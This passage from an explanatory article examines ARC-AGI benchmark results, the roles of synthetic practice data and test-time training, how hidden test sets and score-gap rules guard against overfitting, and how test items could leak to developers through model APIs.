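| The 36,000-task curriculum | 2 | 26.88% |

Repeated runs of the same system typically differ by about two points, so most single results in the table don't mean much. But every model whose further training included generated tasks scored below the average for models trained on real tasks alone. There were only 1,147 real tasks after removing duplicates.

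These runs measure only what more lookalike practice adds to a system that has already had plenty, so they aren't evidence that such practice doesn't work. In terms of the toy model, the first generator may already have covered most of what the system could learn from generated puzzles, leaving the second to add little except its own peculiarities.

The mixtures also diluted the real tasks. In the run with 95,993 generated tasks, the model trained on two versions of each real task, compared with 16 for the model trained only on real tasks. Some of the difference could come from having fewer versions of the real tasks.

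Still, the results suggest that training data's resemblance to the test matters more than its volume. The 1,147 real tasks included the 120 public evaluation tasks, which are probably the closest available match to the hidden ones. A developer gained more from training on these repeatedly than from adding tens of thousands of puzzles that looked different.

### How much of the score comes from learning during the test

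NVARC's system also learns from each hidden puzzle. It makes 128 versions of the puzzle's demonstrations by rotating, mirroring and recolouring them, and trains a small add-on to the model on these for one pass. It then runs the model on 16 versions of the test input, searches for output grids to which the model assigns a high probability, and submits the two that score best across several versions. It resets the add-on before the next puzzle.

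Nguyen and Trinh also ran the model without test-time training or the search, and had another language model pick two of the answers the first proposed. This setup scored 10.42%, compared with 28.96% for the full procedure.

The comparison rests on a single run and removes several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of test-time training. But it is evidence against the idea that NVARC's model simply recognises the hidden puzzles from practice, because a model that did so shouldn't have needed so much help during the test.

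In a smaller experiment, NVARC's model was tested on 30 puzzles from Nguyen and Trinh's own collection, which it had never practised and which look quite different from ARC's. It solved two without test-time training and six with it, so learning from the demonstrations helped on these puzzles too.

None of this shows that the earlier practice is unnecessary. Test-time training may work well because the model has already learned how grids, objects and colours behave and only has to adjust to one rule. Applying the same procedure to the language model NVARC started from, before any training on ARC-style puzzles, would settle the question. In its announcement about NVARC, NVIDIA credits synthetic data, test-time training and disciplined engineering, but doesn't say how many points each added.

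### Practice on answers and practice on reasoning

Large reasoning models respond differently to practice. Nguyen and Trinh first trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 37,201 examples, about 97% of them synthetic, to give the answer grid immediately, without reasoning. The trained model scored 2.08% on the semi-private tasks, hardly better than the 1.5% ARC Prize had measured for the original model with reasoning switched off. After they trained it further on official tasks, again without reasoning, it failed all nine test inputs they tried from five of the tasks it had trained on.

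Training the original model on its own correct reasoning made little difference. With one attempt per input and a fixed limit on the length of its reasoning, it solved 63 of 172 public evaluation inputs, compared with 57 before, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

For 90 of those 172 inputs, the training data contained a correct chain of reasoning. The trained and untrained models each solved 46 of them. Direct contamination didn't measurably help, probably because the model saw each solution only once and had produced the reasoning itself. Finding test inputs in the training data therefore doesn't prove that they inflated the score.

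Synthetic tasks were no better for training a model to reason. One training set contained 1,000 generated tasks, with explanations of their rules placed where the model normally writes its reasoning. The model trained on this set solved 9 of the 172 inputs, while a model trained on its own reasoning under the same conditions solved 37. The first model began 149 of its 172 attempts with the words "Solution summary", and all 149 were wrong. It had apparently learned to state a rule without first looking for one, although the two training sets also differed in other ways.

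Nguyen and Trinh nevertheless raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how it used its twelve hours of computing time. For instance, they gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second. They also had the model write a program after each answer and checked it against the demonstrations. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the untrained model with no time limit, so much of the improvement came from fitting existing ability into the competition's limits.

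Their best result, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger open model that they did not train on ARC puzzles. They removed some of its components to fit it on the competition's hardware, using ARC's training tasks to help decide which to keep. They also gave it a tool for checking programs.

| Model | ARC-specific training by NVARC or by Nguyen and Trinh | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
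| NVARC's model | 3.26 million samples, then 1,147 real tasks | 33.06% (average of five runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,036 chains of reasoning | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | None | 56.67% |

The model with the most known practice scored lowest, and the one with the least scored highest. The models differ enormously in size and general ability, so these results don't show that practice hurts. They do mean that by late 2026 an entrant could gain more by starting from a stronger general model than by making more puzzles.

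The middle column leaves out the data that Qwen's developer, Alibaba, trained the models on before releasing them. If that data included ARC-style puzzles, part of a stronger base model's advantage comes from practice it had already had. The models' weights are public, but they don't reveal the training data.

### From 24% to 91% in a year

The ARC Prize competition should be a good place to test these explanations. Entries run offline on identical hardware, and ARC Prize's 2026 rules require participants to publish their solutions before they receive an official private score.

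Chollet and colleagues report that the top three teams on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks in 2025 were NVARC with 24.03%, the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. All three used some form of learning during the test. NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning system from 2024 and added a large amount of synthetic data, but its 7.5-point lead over the ARChitects may not be due to that data alone.

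The two entries differed in much more than the number of generated puzzles, so the comparison isn't that clean. In the first half of the 2025 competition, the ARChitects improved their old system by adding training data, training on one test puzzle at a time and searching more deeply. They then submitted a different kind of model, which fills in a whole grid and repeatedly revises it instead of writing it cell by cell.

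A year later, the scores were much higher. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private tasks, and that four teams passed 85%. The rules on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page set 85% as the threshold for a bonus prize. Tufa Labs came second and also won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also describes Chen's score as coming from an offline evaluation on hidden tasks.

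Neither article separates how much generated tasks, base models and test-time training each contributed to these scores. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's progress in planning, memory and exploration, which are mainly the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests. That explanation is too general to show how many points each of the three factors added.

Indirect evidence suggests that NVARC's kind of practice was not enough. NVARC's model was public, so every team in 2026 could start from a model already trained on those 3.26 million samples. Nguyen and Trinh scored at most 34.86% with it, even after further training on real tasks and better scheduling. Something else must account for most of the gap between that score and 91.25%, whether a stronger base model, a better method of learning during the test, or much better generated puzzles.

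Tufa Labs' earlier work on ARC-AGI-3 supports the first explanation, at least for games. According to ARC Prize's write-up of the June 2026 milestone prizes, the team's entry used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which played by writing code. The team attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that its hand-built tools made its results worse. However, this was not the system that scored 72.56% in the final results, and the same question about the base model's training data applies.

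Since the winning solutions are open source, other researchers can test the explanations. They could retrain Chen's system without whatever generated puzzles it used, or keep the puzzles and switch off its learning during the test, and see how far the score falls. The first experiment requires enough computing power to retrain the model, and is possible only if the training data was published along with the finished weights. Neither experiment would reveal the effect of lookalike puzzles if another company had already trained the base model on them.

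### Systems that hardly practise

Another way to judge the value of practice is to see how far a system gets without it. CompressARC has almost no practice, since it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues describe it as a network with 76,000 parameters that starts each puzzle with random weights, trains for about 20 minutes and gives one answer.

CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle. Listing the colour of every cell in the rebounding-line puzzle would take a lot of space. Describing a line that starts in a corner and turns whenever it meets red takes less, and this description also determines the missing grid. CompressARC doesn't put the rule into words, but it adjusts its weights to reproduce the known grids while penalising complicated solutions, which has a similar effect.

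CompressARC solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 34% of its easier training tasks. It scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Its designers gave it some help by building the network to treat rotated and recoloured grids alike. But nobody trained it on lookalikes, so a fair number of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles must contain enough information for a system to solve them without practice.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that also looks for short descriptions, but writes them as readable rules and uses no neural network. It repeatedly makes small changes to candidate rules and keeps the promising ones, with hand-written pattern detectors guiding the search. It scores 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. Each task takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035.

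Case and Danger compare this to the top three private scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. The comparison favors AlexNot because its developers could look at the public tasks while writing the detectors, and nobody could see the private ones. Writing detectors by hand is also a form of preparation. In Chollet's terms, AlexNot has very little experience but a lot of built-in priors.

They also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and got 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh's four runs of NVARC's model averaged 28.96%, so the combination gained about 2.6 points, not much more than the usual variation between runs. If AlexNot solved 13.33% of the hidden tasks independently of NVARC's system, the pair could reach about 38%. AlexNot may do worse on hidden tasks, or it may mostly solve puzzles that NVARC's system can already solve. Combining the systems may also exclude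 some correct answers, because only two answers are permitted.

Between these systems and NVARC are small networks that learn from ARC's own puzzles but start with no general language training. The three in this group scored as follows:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Vision ARC | 60.4% | |

The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 competition's top paper award, has seven million parameters and improves its answer in repeated steps. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) describes Vision ARC, a model trained "solely on ARC data". Vision ARC treats each puzzle as a picture to transform and also uses test-time training.

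These scores do not necessarily mean that a network can infer the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model receives a label with each puzzle, an arbitrary identifier whose meaning it learns during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing the correct labels with a blank label or random ones, while leaving the grids and the network unchanged, reduced accuracy from 40% to zero.

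The network can't work out a puzzle's rule just from seeing a grid. It needs to have trained on that puzzle's demonstrations under the puzzle's label. For a few-shot benchmark, this is legitimate learning, although it happens by adjusting weights instead of by reasoning. Even if one could call it memorising the puzzle, what the network has memorised comes from the few examples the test provides, and it still has to apply the rule to a new input.

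The systems with little practice lost most of their score when the puzzles became harder. From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC fell from 20% to 4%, Vakde's network from 44% to 7%, and the Tiny Recursive Model from 45% to 8%. NVARC scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, three times the Tiny Recursive Model's score, and its 100,000 practice puzzles may explain the difference.

Practice on lookalikes may have raised NVARC's score, but its model is also more than 500 times the size of the Tiny Recursive Model and began as a language model trained on a large amount of text and code. Systems without such practice might therefore score low more because they are weak learners than because they lack practice. Their scores show that systems can do at least this well without lookalikes, and those scores can rise as methods improve.

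Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026, well above NVARC's winning score of the year before. "From scratch" means only that the network did not start from a pretrained model. If it learned from ARC's own puzzles, the result is the best evidence so far that sample-efficient learning can replace a large base model. If it learned from a million generated puzzles, the result instead shows how far practice can take a small network. Someone would have to look at the training data to tell which.

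## What hidden test sets protect and what they do not

Benchmark organisers usually guard against unfair preparation by keeping some test items secret. ARC Prize sorts its tasks into three sets by who can see them. Anyone can download the public set and train on it. ARC Prize sends the semi-private set to commercial models over the internet, which carries some risk of leaks, and uses the scores for its main leaderboard. Only a few trusted parties can access the fully private set, which decides the final ranking in the competition. Chollet and colleagues call this set "theoretically free from leakage".

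| Version | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training tasks, 400 evaluation tasks | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training tasks, 120 evaluation tasks | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 | 55 |

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, the public training tasks are simpler than the rest, so only the public evaluation tasks allow a fair comparison with hidden ones. The guide also says that the standings entrants see during a competition come from the semi-private tasks.

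### What secrecy prevents

ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on every public game of ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the program replays moves that people made. It learns nothing and would have no moves to replay on a hidden game. ARC Prize therefore never puts public scores on its official leaderboard.

Hidden test sets also expose subtler tailoring. When ARC Prize first tried out the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, it ran five systems on both sets and published the scores in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

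| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program-writing system | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, and its developer could study the public tasks while writing those operations. It scored 22 points lower on tasks that no outsider had seen, losing more than half of its public score. That gap is about five times what chance would typically produce with sets of this size. The gaps for the three language models are small enough that each could be due to chance.

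ARC Prize did not know why most systems did better on the public tasks. It suggested that the cause might be small samples, contaminated models, solutions that overfitted the public examples, or easier public tasks, since Chollet had made those first. Greenblatt's result counts a little against the last explanation, because easier public tasks should have helped his system too. But one result with a margin of error of several points can't rule it out.

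### Rebuilding a test to look for memorising

Researchers have had the same difficulty with benchmarks that never had a hidden set. They can write new questions in the style of the old ones and see whether scores fall.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI compared models' scores on GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems, with their scores on a new set called GSM1k. They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and matched these to the originals on, among other things, the number of steps in the solution and how many people could solve them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading commercial models scored about the same on both. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text also tended to have larger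 gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

A fall in scores could also mean that the new questions are harder. Jacob Haimes and colleagues addressed this in *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), which introduced "retro-holdouts", hidden test sets built after the original benchmark's release. Before trusting such a set, they checked that models older than the original benchmark did equally well on both sets, that the two sets were similar in meaning, and that neither a trained classifier nor people could tell them apart. They made a retro-holdout for part of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and found that some models' scores on the original were inflated by as much as 16 points.

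Both studies are about models from 2024 or earlier. Their method still works for finding memorised questions, but it can't detect practice on similar ones. The models that did equally well on GSM8k and GSM1k had almost certainly trained on huge numbers of school maths problems, and the new problems were deliberately of the same kind. Such practice is not a problem for a maths test, which is meant to measure skill at maths, but it matters a great deal for a few-shot benchmark.

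### Why lookalike practice can leave no gap

A little algebra shows what a gap between public and hidden scores depends on. Let S be the share of tasks that a system can solve without having seen the answers, and suppose that the public and hidden tasks come from the same task distribution, so that S is the same for both. If the system has also memorised a share m of the public answers, its scores are

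public = m + (1 − m)S

hidden = S

gap = m(1 − S)

If a generator of lookalike tasks covers the public and hidden tasks equally well, practising on its output raises both scores together. A system that has memorised nothing therefore has no gap between its public and hidden scores before or after the practice, even if its hidden score has doubled.

If a system has memorised some of the public answers, practice narrows the gap between its public and hidden scores. For example, a system that has memorised 20% of the public answers and can solve 40% of tasks without memorised answers scores 52% on the public set and 40% on the hidden one, a gap of 12 points. If practice raises that 40% to 80%, the scores become 84% and 80%. The gap shrinks to 4 points, although the system remembers as many answers as before.

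A leak shrinks the gap too. If the system has memorised a share L of the hidden answers, the gap becomes (m − L)(1 − S). In the example, a leak of about 13% would also reduce the gap from 12 points to 4. A real improvement in reasoning that raised S to 80% without any puzzle practice would have the same effect.

The assumption of equal coverage will not hold for every generator. A generator that only makes more examples of the public tasks' own rules, as Hodel's does for the training tasks, helps most on those tasks and should leave a gap between public and hidden scores. Generators that invent new rules, like those behind BARC and NVARC, are more likely to help on both sets. Comparing the two scores therefore detects crude preparation better than sophisticated preparation.

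ARC Prize has become more cautious about what hidden tasks can show. When it launched its programme for certifying scores in November 2025, it said that testing on unseen tasks ensures that systems "are truly demonstrating general reasoning capabilities". By April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* conceded that a developer can beat such a test if the hidden tasks are too similar to the public ones and the model has trained on enough generated tasks.

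According to its guide, ARC Prize calibrated the evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2 so that their difficulty, judged by both human and AI performance, differs by less than one point. This fixed a defect of ARC-AGI-1 and makes memorising easier to detect. But when sets resemble each other closely, practice on one can also improve scores on another. Making the hidden tasks deliberately different limits this effect, but then a gap between scores on the two sets is hard to interpret.

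Preparation can help with some withheld test items and not others, as an experiment with games shows. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses, the software around a model, using three public games. It then tested the harnesses on the remaining public games, which the researchers had not been able to see. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of one game, TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. TR87 was not among the three games the researchers worked from, so this harness apparently did transfer to at least one unseen game, although ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't. Withholding a game therefore doesn't remove the benefit of preparation if the game happens to suit what the developer prepared.

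### ARC Prize's rules for the gap

The version of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* in force in November 2026 uses the gap between public and semi-private scores in two ways.

The foundation tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores to check whether the semi-private set is becoming less reliable. The public tasks have always been open to everyone, so overfitting should mostly inflate public scores. If the gap narrows over the years, the foundation treats this as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks are becoming exposed or that developers are overfitting to them too.

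It also uses the gap to check individual systems. When ARC Prize selects an outside developer's open-source system for verification, it runs the system on the semi-private tasks and accepts the score only if it is in "good agreement" with the public one. The permitted difference depends on the version:

| Version | Set on which ARC Prize expects higher scores | Permitted difference |
|---|---|---|
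| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | ±10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | ±3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | ±15 points |

By this rule, the 2020 winner's 22-point gap would have failed and Greenblatt's system would have passed.

The two uses conflict, since a small gap is reassuring for a single system but worrying as a trend. Both are reasonable, because a system tuned to the public tasks should show a large gap, and a leak of the semi-private tasks should shrink gaps across many models. But together they mean that no size of gap can clear a system of suspicion. A narrowing gap is also what we would expect if models were simply getting better, as in the example above, where the gap fell from 12 points to 4.

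The best models also score so high on the semi-private sets that their public scores can't be much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Whatever the model has memorised, its public score can be at most 4.2 points higher than its semi-private score on ARC-AGI-2, and no higher on ARC-AGI-3. Ten entries on the page, from three companies, have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so their semi-private scores can no longer be used to rank them either.

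### How much of a gap is chance

Two sets of 120 tasks will rarely give identical scores, even if they are equally hard and the system has memorised nothing. Suppose that each task is an independent draw that the system either passes or fails, and that its true score is p. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far apart the two scores typically fall by luck, is

√(2 × p(1 − p) ÷ 120)

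This is about 6.5 points at a true score of 50% and about 3.9 points at 90%. Both are larger than the ±3 points that ARC Prize permits on ARC-AGI-2.

On these assumptions, a system with a true score of 50% and no gain from memorising would fall within the ±3-point band only about 35% of the time. With a true score of 90%, it would do so about 55% of the time. The rule would therefore reject a large share of the systems it should accept. It would reject a larger share of systems that had memorised tasks, but a system whose public score had risen from 45% to 55% through memorising would still pass about 11% of the time. For ±3 points to equal two standard errors at a true score of 50%, each set would need about 2,200 tasks.

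The calculation probably exaggerates the problem. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, so they should give closer scores than two random draws would. Some tasks also have more than one test grid, and the leaderboard appears to give partial credit for them, which would make scores a little steadier. For instance, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page lists a score of 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which is not a whole number of tasks out of 120.

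Even if the sets matched perfectly, scores would still vary by chance from run to run. The same page shows the DeepSeek model failing three of the first 17 public tasks at its highest reasoning setting but solving them at the next one down. Nguyen and Trinh found that repeated runs of one system on the same semi-private tasks typically differed by about two points. ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average. The true figure for ARC-AGI-2 is therefore probably between two and 6.5 points, depending on how well the sets match. A band of ±3 is defensible but a little tight at the low end of that range, while at the high end, landing within the band is mostly a matter of chance.

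The bands for the other versions are looser. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks, so the standard error is about 5.6 points at a true score of 50%, and the ±10 band is nearly two standard errors either way. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public and 55 semi-private games, each scored from 0 to 100% rather than pass or fail. At an average score of 50%, the standard error can be as high as 12 points if the system scores 100% on half the games and 0% on the rest, but it is lower if the system does moderately well on all of them.

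### Are the public games easier or harder?

Interpreting a gap between scores on the two sets requires knowing how a system without special preparation would do on each. The foundation has published two contradictory answers for ARC-AGI-3.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as "intentionally easier for both humans and AI" and the hidden games as much harder, with a broader range of mechanics. In its testing policy, as it stood in November, ARC Prize instead calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones and expects semi-private scores to be higher. The policy doesn't give a reason or mention the earlier description.

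Perhaps the foundation changed its mind after seeing how models performed. Games that designers and human players find easy could still be hard for AI. Or one of the two documents could be wrong.

One published comparison fits the older description better, but it is weak evidence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The difference is only 5.6 points, and the standard error at those scores could be as high as 7.7.

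The contradiction matters for the gap test because the same pair of scores can support opposite accusations. Suppose a system scores 60% on both sets. If the semi-private games are harder, its semi-private score is suspiciously high, and some of those games may have leaked. If they are easier, its public score is suspiciously high, and the developer may have tuned the system to the public games.

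The ±15 band doesn't help, because it treats higher and lower scores the same. Suppose the policy is right and an unprepared system would score 10 points higher on the semi-private games. A system that scores 14 points lower on them would still pass, even though that is 24 points below the expected difference.

ARC Prize also had people try the hidden games, so their results could settle which set is harder, at least for people. But *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* released recordings only for the 25 public games, 342 in all. Completion rates varied widely between those games. All ten participants finished r11l, for example, but only six of twelve finished tr87. ARC Prize could publish the average completion rate for each hidden set without revealing the games.

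Outsiders have similarly little data on AI systems. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only for the public set and gives just the totals for the hidden ones. ARC Prize reports that one winner of a June 2026 milestone prize found that checks on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard scores. That could be because the hidden games are different, or because the 25 public games are too few to measure small improvements.

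A comparison also has to use the same harness on both sets. Schema, a harness from Zeng and colleagues, has a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They report about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on the semi-private games, but most of the difference could come from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a large gain for the same model from much simpler changes, which let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. On the semi-private games alone, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's memory features. Until someone runs Schema on hidden games, its public scores aren't evidence for or against a real gap between public and hidden performance.

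### How repeated scoring wears out a hidden set

A hidden test set loses some of its value each time the organisers report a score on it, even if developers never see the tasks. Developers keep the changes that raised their score, and some of those changes helped only by chance on those particular tasks.

Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a system, all with a true score of 50%, to a hidden set of 120 ARC tasks. If the versions' results are independent, the best one will score about 61%. The extra 11 points are luck, so that version would score about 50% on a fresh set. Real versions of one system succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the inflation is usually smaller.

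Competitions report many scores. Chollet and colleagues count 15,154 entries in 2025. In 2026, according to Faisal, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, or about 12 per team. A single team can also use a set heavily, as Nguyen and Trinh did with 189 runs on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Those runs compared very different systems, and the differences between the best and worst results are far too large to be luck, but the highest score from so many runs still probably overstates the system's ability a little.

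Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine learning competitions, that an entrant can climb a leaderboard without looking at the questions. On a test with yes-or-no answers, the entrant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 questions and 100 random submissions, the combined answers would get about 57% right. The gain over 50% grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions.

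Their remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the feedback. An entrant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise sees the old score again. Lucky guesses rarely clear the margin, so they reveal almost nothing. Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions on n test items, the error in the leaderboard's best score is at most on the order of

(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

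The number of submissions appears in this bound only inside a logarithm, so on a set of 120 items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the bound by about 14%. A bound proportional to the square root of the number of submissions would grow tenfold.

The bound is not much use to ARC Prize, though, because it also depends on the number of items. With 120 tasks and 100 submissions, it comes to about 43 percentage points, before counting any constant factor. The guarantee only becomes informative with many thousands of items, and ARC Prize can't make that many hidden tasks by hand. The random-guessing attack wouldn't work on ARC, since a random grid is practically never right, so the realistic danger is ordinary tuning.

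ARC Prize protects against tuning mainly by showing entrants their scores on one set of tasks, the semi-private set, and judging the competition on another, the private set. An entry that does well on the semi-private tasks by luck gains no advantage on the private ones, but practice on lookalike tasks still helps to the extent that both sets draw on the same rules. ARC Prize tells companies with commercial models that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. It also plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, so that the scores that matter most come from tasks that have had little exposure.

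## How test items leak through model APIs

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers. Customers use these models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. To test such a model on hidden tasks, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the company that would gain most from seeing them. API leakage happens when hidden test items reach a developer this way.

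ARC Prize's results page has 38 entries dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026, for models from 14 developers, and every entry has a score on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize therefore sent each of that version's 120 semi-private tasks to a model at least 38 times. If each entry had an independent 1% risk of a leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 32%.

### From request to training data

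A request for an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task contains the demonstration pairs and the test input. ARC Prize keeps the output grid to check the model's answer, so a leaked request doesn't include the solution. The missing solutions used to be a real obstacle, but leading models now solve more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks, so a developer could have its own model supply most of the answers. In ARC-AGI-3, the provider receives the screens of each game and the model's moves, but not the game's code. The screens change when a level ends, so the provider can also tell which moves won.

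Sending the tasks to model APIs, the first step towards a training set, is well documented, and ARC Prize acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time".

Anthropic keeps requests to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Automated systems scan them for signs of misuse, and a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged content. Anthropic can keep that content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. A coloured-grid puzzle probably won't set off a filter for cyberattacks, so a reviewer is unlikely to see one.

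Stored requests could end up in training data without any bad intentions, though this is only a possibility. For example, a team might collect requests that its model handled badly, pay people to write better answers, and train on the result. A hard ARC puzzle is the kind of request this process would pick up. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will.

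Outsiders can't check such promises against the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes that data only as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. There is no public evidence that a semi-private ARC task has entered a training set through an API, but such evidence would be unlikely to become public.

### What one leaked task is worth

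Memorising one leaked task out of 120 adds at most 0.8 points to a score, but a developer can gain more by using the task to generate training data. A coding agent can write a program that produces thousands of examples of its rule, as Zhao and colleagues' agent did for official training tasks. A language model can then combine the rule with others, as BARC did with its 160 seeds.

In the earlier toy model, a generator couldn't produce 100 of 1,000 rules, so 10% of the test stayed unpractised however long the generator ran. Suppose those 100 rules form ten equal families, such as puzzles whose output is larger than the input, and that seeing one task from a family lets the developer add the whole family.

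If all 120 semi-private tasks leaked, about 12 would come from the ten missing families. Twelve tasks drawn at random would cover about seven of those families on average, so the unpractised share would fall from 10% to about 3%. It would also fall on the fully private set, even though none of that set's tasks had leaked.

Training on lookalikes of leaked tasks makes the leak hard to notice. A system that memorises the leaked tasks does no better on other hidden tasks, so a second hidden set exposes it, but training on lookalikes improves scores on both sets. The developer could also delete the originals before training, so a search of the training data wouldn't find them.

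A leaked task helps a developer much less if their training-data generator already makes similar ones. ARC-AGI-2 has so many public tasks that a developer may have little left to learn from the hidden ones. A leak from ARC-AGI-3 would probably reveal more, because only 25 of its 135 games are public.

### How much data reached developers, and what it was worth

Simone Balloccu and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, estimated how much test data researchers had given OpenAI. They searched 255 papers that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release for experiments run through the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on those conversations, whereas from March 2023 it no longer trained on API requests by default. By their count, researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

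The study shows that researchers can give away test data on a large scale without meaning to. It measured exposure, so it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on any of these samples. Many of the benchmarks were also public already.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined what a developer can gain from such data. It studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site sends the prompts to the models' providers, so a company collects many prompts if its models appear often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

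They then trained a small model on mixtures with different amounts of arena data. On ArenaHard, a test of 500 prompts drawn from the arena, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained without arena data and 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. It showed no such gain on a test of general knowledge.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of the paper's figures. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't measure what would happen with the arena's human voters. That is a fair objection to any claim about leaderboard positions, but it matters less here because the experiment still shows that prompts from a test's own distribution can be good training data. The arena has no fixed set of questions to memorise, so the model mostly gained from learning what visitors tend to ask and which answers they prefer.

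### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The main protection against API leakage is zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store requests or answers. ARC Prize requires this agreement from every provider whose models it tests. In June 2026, a new Anthropic policy conflicted with this requirement.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted customers. It required 30-day data retention for both, even from organisations that already had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic explained that some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and software that checks each request separately will miss the pattern.

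Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default, and the company recorded every access in a log that reviewers could not alter. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* (lebovic), a Hacker News discussion, quotes Anthropic's promise in its June policy not to train new Claude models on the data.

ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June article in The Batch, reports that the foundation did not want to expose its hidden tasks to the retention rule, and that it offered to publish scores once it could test without handing over the tasks. Other evaluators went ahead with testing, including Vals AI, which also uses proprietary tests.

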